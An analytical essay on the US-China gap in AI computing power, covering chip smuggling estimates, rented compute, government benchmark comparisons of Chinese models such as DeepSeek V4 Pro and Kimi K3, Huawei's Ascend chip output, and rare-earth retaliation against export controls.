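SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger, and roughly as much as all Chinese companies combined legally owned at the end of 2025. The world's largest site in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and according to Epoch AI the record has since doubled every seven months. Horinger is therefore a little over two years behind the record. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would leave it further behind if the record keeps doubling at that rate.

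Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. These sites are large, but not by American standards. Horinger has about 40 times the computing power of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3, although it probably serves many customers with different needs.

### Smuggled chips

In *Diversion and resale*, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's total.

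Epoch AI combined two estimates of the computing power diverted to China. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted. Epoch AI discounted that figure for allegations that may be false and scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

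The first estimate depends mainly on what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists detect. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Two cases, involving servers from the manufacturer Supermicro and chips imported by the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of known cases. Most of the allegations had not been proved in court when Epoch AI made its estimate. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors alleged that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company but specified only $510 million worth that reached China.

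The analyst Aqib Zakaria put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, well within Epoch AI's range. This agreement counts for less because both estimates draw on the same study by the think tank CNAS. Zakaria started from its estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its dealer model from it. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, equates an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two cutting-edge supercomputers in early 2026.

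Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis give a higher figure, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. An eight-chip server draws up to about 10 kilowatts with H100s and about 14 with B200s, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s or 840,000 B200s, which have the computing power of 2.1 million H100s. This range is roughly two to three times Epoch AI's central estimate, although the SemiAnalysis figure also covers most of 2026.

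Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China. Chinese customs record where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The gap is therefore not in itself evidence of smuggling. It does show a large trade through third countries, but much of that trade could be in ordinary servers that need no licence.

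Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Servers that reach China through Indonesia and Malaysia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary servers, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect trade that year. The high average is good evidence that many of these servers contain AI chips, but it can't show how many. It also can't show which ones lacked a required licence, and some sales of H200s to China were legal in 2026. They call the public statistics "infallible", but acknowledge that import and export records always disagree to some extent.

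Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares the two countries' trade records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade with Malaysia alone could account for more than half of the low end of Epoch AI's range.

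On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), it was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. Because Huang had strong commercial reasons to deny it, his admission leaves little doubt that smuggling occurs, though the amount is still open to dispute.

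### Chips in Hong Kong and chips for rent

The amount of legal trade is also uncertain. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licences to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, but its records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. Several big Chinese internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Counting each H200 as one H100, the stockpile equals about half of what Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025, but the chips can't be used to train models while they are in storage.

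Rented chips may add more to China's computing power than smuggled ones do. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts Chinese use of foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure is now probably too high, because the forecast dates from October, a few weeks before Washington restricted such rentals. Opening the December hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

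The five big American companies own about 15 million H100-equivalents. How large their advantage looks depends on what counts as Chinese:

| Chinese compute | H100-equivalents | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Legally bought or made in China, end of 2025 | 1.2 million | 12 to 1 |
| With smuggled chips (central estimate) | 1.9 million | 8 to 1 |
| With chips rented abroad in 2026 | 2.9 million | 5 to 1 |

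Depending on where smuggling falls in Epoch AI's range, the second ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 10. The third ratio is too low, because it compares Chinese rentals in 2026 with American chips in 2025, and because some of the rented chips may belong to the American companies. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the lag formula converts the three ratios into lags of 13, 11 and 8 months. National totals are a rough guide to what any one developer can use, though, and the American companies also use computing power to run search engines, social networks and other people's websites.

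### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight months

The main official measurement of the gap between American and Chinese models comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department also runs the chip controls, so CAISI is not entirely disinterested. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated V4 Pro, DeepSeek's newest model, and concluded that it was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026).

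CAISI used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of problems, in five fields, and combined the results with a method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ, and assumes that:

probability of solving the problem = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A computer estimates each model's ability and each problem's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a problem by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as high. V4 Pro would solve about 7 per cent of the problems that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving.

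V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. The individual results help explain the difference:

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
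| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% |

V4 Pro is within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks. CAISI gives each field equal weight, and cyber and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each, so the three benchmarks at the top of the table carry half the weight. These three are also hard for outsiders to check, because CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it, most of the ARC-AGI-2 problems are secret, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. Another equally sensible choice of fields could produce a lag of five months or ten.

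There is a good reason to keep benchmarks secret, however. A developer can train on public ones, deliberately or not, and the score then overstates the model's ability on new problems. The mathematics benchmarks are also too easy to separate the best models, several of which get nearly everything right. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI's estimate of eight months, read as an average of a very small gap in contest mathematics and a large one in hacking, is more believable than DeepSeek's estimate of two.

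The pattern was similar in an earlier test. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93 per cent to 92, but solved 40 per cent of a set of cyber problems, while GPT-5 solved 74 per cent.

Britain's AI Security Institute has measured a shorter lag in cyber ability, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). It found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The two open models named, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are Chinese. The four-to-seven-month estimate comes from 70 narrow tasks, and the lag was somewhat longer on extended attacks.

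Stanford University researchers put the leading American model 2.7 per cent ahead of its Chinese counterpart, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Such a percentage depends almost entirely on the test and its scale. CAISI's results include no gap in one mathematics contest and a 39-point gap in cybersecurity, so the lead could look very small or very large depending on how the results are averaged.

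### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) later cited Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 as evidence that China "sits at the frontier of the global model race". If so, four years of chip controls had not stopped Chinese developers from building leading models.

A week after the release, the American and British institutes published a joint test that suggested the opposite, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one part, the model had to build a working attack from each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent, better than GLM-5.2's 24 per cent, but it never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest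 models did this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other part was a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while two American models had done so in six and seven.

This preliminary test measured one ability with few tasks, and the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited what the institutes could run. It is strong evidence that K3 trailed in hacking, but it provides little evidence about K3's ability in coding, mathematics or science. K3 could therefore be close to the best models for office work even if it is well behind them for an intelligence agency's work.

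The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak results. That would make sense, because the public versions of American models have safeguards that block many hacking requests, so a company copying their answers would collect few good examples. K3 might also have had less training on hacking tasks.

The institutes turned off the American models' safeguards for the test, but an ordinary customer with bad intentions would face them. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so the practical difference for such a customer is smaller than the difference in scores.

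### How much of the gap the controls caused

Chinese developers complain about a lack of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (January 2026) described a sober mood in the industry over its compute gap with the United States. These people know their own companies, but they also have an incentive to blame chips, because a shortage is a less embarrassing explanation for a weaker model than bad research and can strengthen a request for government help.

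Chinese companies' behaviour supports the complaint. They have bought hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, which may cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and have rented other chips abroad. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek was still generating most of its output on Western hardware. So the controls, or Beijing's preference for domestic chips, have delayed at least one leading developer.

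Chinese developers are short of money as well as chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes their lack of computing power to both the export controls and limited capital, especially for startups. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

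A shortage of electricity explains much less of the gap. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of Chinese power generation that could help narrow it. China also has more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, against 56 in the United States, according to Everlyn and colleagues, though they note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. On their figures, the American lead in data-centre capacity is only 2.3 to 1, far smaller than its lead in AI chips. China has the buildings and the power, but lacks either the AI chips to use in them or the money to buy the chips.

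The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls raise the price of compute for Chinese companies by about 60 per cent. It also cites public reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. At the higher price, that spending buys 6.4 times less computing power than American companies get, compared with 4 times less if there were no controls. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the first gap amounts to a lag of 9.7 months and the second to 7.2, so the controls would account for about two and a half months.

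This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that Chinese companies would spend the same amount either way. If they could buy the best chips freely, they would almost certainly buy more, and better models might bring in more revenue and investment. At the other extreme, if the controls caused the whole spending gap, they would be responsible for nearly ten months.

According to Epoch AI's customs figures, all countries other than the United States and China have together received about 18 per cent of AI compute since 2022. This group includes Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf states, and most of its members could buy American chips with few restrictions for most of that period. A small share is therefore normal for a country without America's giant technology companies. China has more large technology companies and AI developers than most of these places, so without export controls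 it might well have bought more than they did, but it is hard to believe that it would have matched the United States.

CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That would roughly equal all the computing power that Chinese companies owned, smuggled and rented in the table above. But at an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost $90 billion, well over Alibaba's three-year spending plan. Chinese companies might be able to raise that much over time, but they probably couldn't do so immediately.

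Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls. Comparing China before and after October 2022 doesn't help much, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month and American companies began buying chips on a scale nobody had planned for. China's share of computing power would probably have fallen even if it had been free to buy any chips it wanted. Later rule changes don't isolate the effect of the controls any better, because Chinese companies stockpiled chips before the changes, smuggled them in afterward and rented others elsewhere.

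Beijing's own restrictions make the comparison even harder. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted the imports, and in 2026 it left most of the H200s in Hong Kong. The chips China went without are an indirect effect of the American controls if those controls persuaded Chinese leaders that they could never rely on American chips, but not if Beijing would have favoured Huawei anyway.

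## How China's chipmaking and trade retaliation change the effect

In 2022, Nvidia sold about 95 per cent of the AI chips that Chinese customers bought, according to an estimate Allen cited for CSIS. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts have since suggested Chinese companies will supply 90 per cent of their home market. This suggests that export controls can weaken their own effect over time, because the longer a country goes without a foreign product, the more reason it has to make its own. The controls haven't necessarily failed, though, since the Chinese replacements could be slow and scarce.

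### A guaranteed market for Chinese chips

Before the US banned the export of Nvidia's best chips to China, Chinese chip designers couldn't win customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and without customers they couldn't earn the money to improve. Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, made this worse, since developers who switched to another company's chips had to solve many hard software problems again. The ban removes this competition. Chinese AI companies suffer at first, but their orders go to designers such as Huawei and Cambricon, which can spread the cost of each design over more chips. Nvidia also loses revenue that could have paid for research.

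Allen thought this reasoning was sound, but only as an objection to a ban on chips alone. The October 2022 policy also restricted the software for designing advanced chips, the machines for making them and the parts for building those machines, and a guaranteed market is little use to a company that can't make chips to sell. A Chinese designer might pirate an old version of the American software, but the foreign direct product rule barred any factory abroad from making the resulting AI chip. Chinese factories couldn't buy American machines for making processors at 16 nanometres or below, and the most advanced plants lost the American engineers who repaired their existing machines. A Chinese company that tried to build its own machines would have to do without American components.

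Part of this reply has turned out to be wrong. In 2022 SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had only just begun mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, and Allen believed that Washington was trying to shut that production line down. SMIC now mass-produces chips with a 7-nanometre process. To get ahead of the ban, Chinese factories had bought equipment far faster than they needed it, and companies in other countries still sell them some equipment that American companies can't. Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's plans notes that export controls cover Lam Research's machines for etching the deep holes that connect stacked chips, but not the machines made by its Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron.

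China still makes advanced chips despite the equipment controls, which have had more effect on how many it can make and how good they are.

### From lithography to a finished Ascend chip

Huawei designs the Ascend series, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Chipmaking relies on lithography, in which a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has not let it sell any to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses older machines, whose longer-wavelength light draws coarser lines. It gets finer lines by exposing the same layer several times, which slows production, raises costs and creates more chances for error.

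Epoch AI expects this to hold SMIC at roughly a 5-nanometre process until at least 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The process that the Taiwanese company TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million, roughly twice as many.

The next loss comes from yield, the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random across a wafer, then approximately:

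yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre AI chip would have a yield of 12 per cent.

This probably explains why Huawei has moved to smaller pieces of processor silicon. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, contained two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 2026 model, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would raise the share of pieces that work from 18 to 35 per cent. The actual share may be higher, because chipmakers can use some faulty pieces by switching off the damaged parts.

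Huawei could use the larger pieces in 2025 because many of them reportedly came from TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got round the controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through another company, Sophgo. American rules now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule, best known for limiting rented computing power, also gives manufacturers fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer lacks American approval.

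The main limit on Huawei's processor output is now the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the processors need. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply nearly all the world's HBM. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, just before the American controls on HBM took effect. Epoch AI assumes that four-fifths of these went to Huawei and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

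China is only beginning to produce its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume by late November 2026, although Huawei was shipping memory of its own without naming the supplier.

Other reports from the autumn also suggest a shortage. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM, and that smugglers bring it into China through Hong Kong using decoy processors. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that at its annual conference in September, Huawei brought forward the release of its next training chip by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up.

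China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the indicated price of its Ascend 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. At $37,000, the B300 offers about six times as much. Cambricon and two smaller companies raised prices by similar amounts, so Chinese designers have the guaranteed market that critics of the ban predicted, but they can't yet make enough chips to meet the demand.

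### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It built the estimate from the sources of memory available for each model:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
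| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column counts each 950 as half an H100 and each 910C as about three-quarters of one. Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100-equivalents. More than 40 per cent of that total depends on foreign HBM, and most of that HBM comes from a stockpile that Huawei can use only once. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure speculative. The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high if Downing is right about how little Chinese manufacturers were making in November.

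Other estimates of Chinese chip output are lower. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a February 2026 memo by Tang and Tran for the Institute for Security and Technology, cited researchers who thought the new American rules would allow almost a million H200 sales. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make that year, which implies Chinese output of less than half a million. The Institute for Progress's comparison with the same H200 quota implies about 250,000 H100-equivalents. The estimates may differ partly because some include weaker chips and chips with foreign memory.

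Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce a quarter as many chips, with less than 4 per cent of the computing power, or 6 per cent at the end of the confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei.

Huawei's disadvantage is smaller for inference, which often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce almost 200 times as much arithmetic capacity as Huawei in 2026, but 71 times as much memory bandwidth.

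China doesn't need to match Nvidia to benefit from making its own chips. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei's 2026 output alone equals almost three-quarters of the AI computing power that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

### What the controls encourage Huawei to build

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend on China's memory makers and on smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM alone could support about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026, but it would get nine times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte, up from 2.7 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia a total advantage of nearly 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

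Smuggling would do little to close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028.

Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories. That would be at least ten times what all Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025, though Nvidia would still be far ahead. In that case, export controls could be preserving a relative US lead, but they would have failed if their aim was to keep China below some fixed level of computing power.

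Huawei also plans to work around the restrictions by stacking layers of processor silicon vertically, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei is trying stacking in phone chips first and expects to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to do something similar with denser silicon.

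Export controls don't cover most of the machines that Huawei needs to bond two layers. Besi, a leading maker of one type of these machines, got about 27 per cent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent in the last quarter. Epoch AI calls these sales a noisy signal, and stacking large, hot AI chips is much harder than stacking phone chips. But the pattern is what one would expect if the controls were pushing Chinese investment into the parts of chipmaking they don't cover.

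The software for Huawei's Ascend chips may be improving faster than the chips themselves. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published versions of several of its programming tools for Ascend. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that the companies work together because Huawei needs a leading developer to test its chips and make them useful, and DeepSeek can't buy all the computing power it needs. They consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. Epoch AI, writing shortly before the release, thought the software was still years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

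### Selling chips to keep China dependent

If a ban gives Huawei its market, selling American chips might win some of it back. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that continued sales would preserve American technological leadership and keep Chinese customers reliant on American products, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, but hold back the best chips. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, was more concerned that Huawei could use a protected home market to grow large enough to compete with Nvidia abroad.

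The argument for selling American AI chips to China has considerable merit. Nvidia still had 95 per cent of the Chinese market in 2022, after years of government plans for self-sufficiency, so customers preferred its chips when they could choose. Developers who stay with CUDA, Nvidia's software, also aren't finding and fixing the faults in Huawei's. And a government that allows sales today can threaten to stop them later.

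Huang has an obvious interest in the matter. *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) describes the congressional hearings on export controls that awaited him after Nvidia's board brought him back as chief executive on 23 November. Some lawmakers counter his argument by saying that the chips could speed China's work on weapons design and intelligence analysis. A more basic problem is that a policy of dependence works only if Beijing lets Chinese companies become dependent.

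Tang and Tran found that the American decision to sell H200s to China did not appear to be altering China's drive to build its own chips and software. They cited reports that Beijing was approving imports selectively, sometimes on condition that buyers also bought Chinese chips in a "70:30" ratio, and had told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary. They expected H200s to be a stopgap while Chinese production grew. Their memo came out only a month after the new American rule, so their judgement was early, but events since then have mostly supported it.

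Beijing relaxed its position in July 2026, when officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still pursuing self-sufficiency.

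*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China and Hong Kong. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that Hong Kong, where they had to stay, can't supply the electricity to run them. This helps explain why 600,000 H200s were in storage there by November.

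If Beijing had admitted 200,000 H200s in 2026, they would have made up less than a fifth of the combined computing power of those chips and Huawei's output. That is enough to help a few companies train better models, but probably not to make the country dependent on them. In the short run, Beijing's limits also have some of the same effect as Washington's export controls, because they keep Chinese developers short of the chips they want.

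Defenders of sales can reply that their policy never had a fair test. By 2026 the United States had been tightening its rules for three years, and it had restricted the H20 and then allowed it again within months. Few governments would rely on such a supplier. Tang and Tran similarly argue that each new demand for monitoring as a condition of sales gives China another reason to use its own chips, which shortens the time American companies have influence there. But if distrust is now the obstacle, another change in American policy will do little to remove it. Sacks himself acknowledged in December 2025, soon after Trump approved the sales, that China seemed to be rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence.

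### Rare earths and the truce

China can also respond to an export control with one of its own. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals whose uses include the powerful magnets in car motors and guided missiles. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them. The next month, Ford had to close a Chicago car factory for a week because it lacked magnets. A magnet shortage can stop a production line within weeks, while a shortage of AI chips takes months or years to weaken AI models.

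The United States has given up some of its controls in return for supplies from China. In May 2025 it restricted sales to China of chip-design software, one of the products that Allen's reply to the critics depended on. It lifted the restriction in early July as part of a deal to restore rare-earth exports. Lutnick connected the H20 with the same deal.

The same thing happened that autumn on a larger scale. On 29 September BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. This "affiliates rule" would have made it much harder for a blacklisted company to buy goods through a subsidiary. Ten days later, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. The measure closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule.

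Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce at the end of October. China suspended its new rare-earth rules for a year, though its April licensing requirements remained, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported that one Chinese company also came off the Entity List. China's retaliation had therefore weakened American enforcement without Chinese factories needing to make more chips.

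The affiliates rule was due to return after a year, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged its suspension until 10 January 2027. On the day the rule had been due to return, China extended its own suspension of measures against 11 American companies and organisations by two months, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). China's announcement did not mention rare earths.

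A week later, a few days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, the Commerce Department released its rule on rented computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times, 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). It also called for a return to talks, so the threat left room for a bargain. The affiliates rule is due to return nine days before public comments on the chip rule close, which gives both governments an obvious opportunity to bargain over the two rules together.

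Rare-earth controls, like chip controls, can become less effective over time because they push the target to develop other sources. After China cut shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan paid for new mines and refining abroad, and over the following decade or so reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60. Progress was slow, and Japan still depends heavily on China. The United States may need a similar amount of time to reduce its own dependence, and Beijing can keep asking for concessions on chips in the meantime.

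### What controls cost American companies

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and three co-authors compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar companies whose customers did not. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent more than expected after the announcements, an average loss of $857 million in market value per company and $130 billion in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

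Suppliers also became more likely to drop unrestricted Chinese customers, and the economists found no sign that suppliers replaced them with customers in the United States or friendly countries. So the controls reduced trade more than the law required, perhaps because companies feared that other customers would be restricted next.

The $130 billion measures what investors expected and doesn't show how much less the companies spent on research. The study also covers a period before most of the AI boom. Nvidia has since had trouble getting enough memory for its chips, so many of the chips it couldn't sell to China probably went to other buyers. The objection about lost research money is stronger for makers of chipmaking equipment, which earned roughly a third of their revenue from China in 2024 and 2025.

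Critics of export controls often cite American satellites as a warning. In 1999, after allegations that satellite makers had helped China improve its rockets, the United States began treating commercial satellites and their parts as munitions. Even sales to allied countries then needed State Department approval, and European manufacturers advertised satellites with no American parts. According to one widely quoted comparison, the American share of the market fell from 83 per cent before the change to 50 per cent about a decade later.

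It is hard to say how much of that decline the controls caused. The telecommunications crash of 2000 and 2001 cut demand for satellites while European manufacturers were merging into stronger competitors. The industry sold only a few dozen large commercial satellites a year, so a handful of orders could shift the shares considerably. In a government survey published in 2007, American space companies attributed about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to the controls. That was a serious loss for small parts suppliers, but the figure came from the companies themselves, which wanted looser rules. Congress allowed most commercial satellites to return to Commerce Department control in 2013.

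Satellite buyers had a good European alternative, while a data-centre operator who can't get Nvidia's chips has few other suppliers, most of them American. The AI chip controls were also aimed mainly at China, so they gave customers elsewhere less reason to avoid American products. The November 2026 rule makes the two cases more alike, because a Malaysian or Brazilian company now needs a licence for advanced chips even if it has no Chinese customers. Huawei can't supply many of those companies while it lacks enough memory chips for its customers at home, but it may be able to by the end of the decade.

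## What AI computing power adds to military capability

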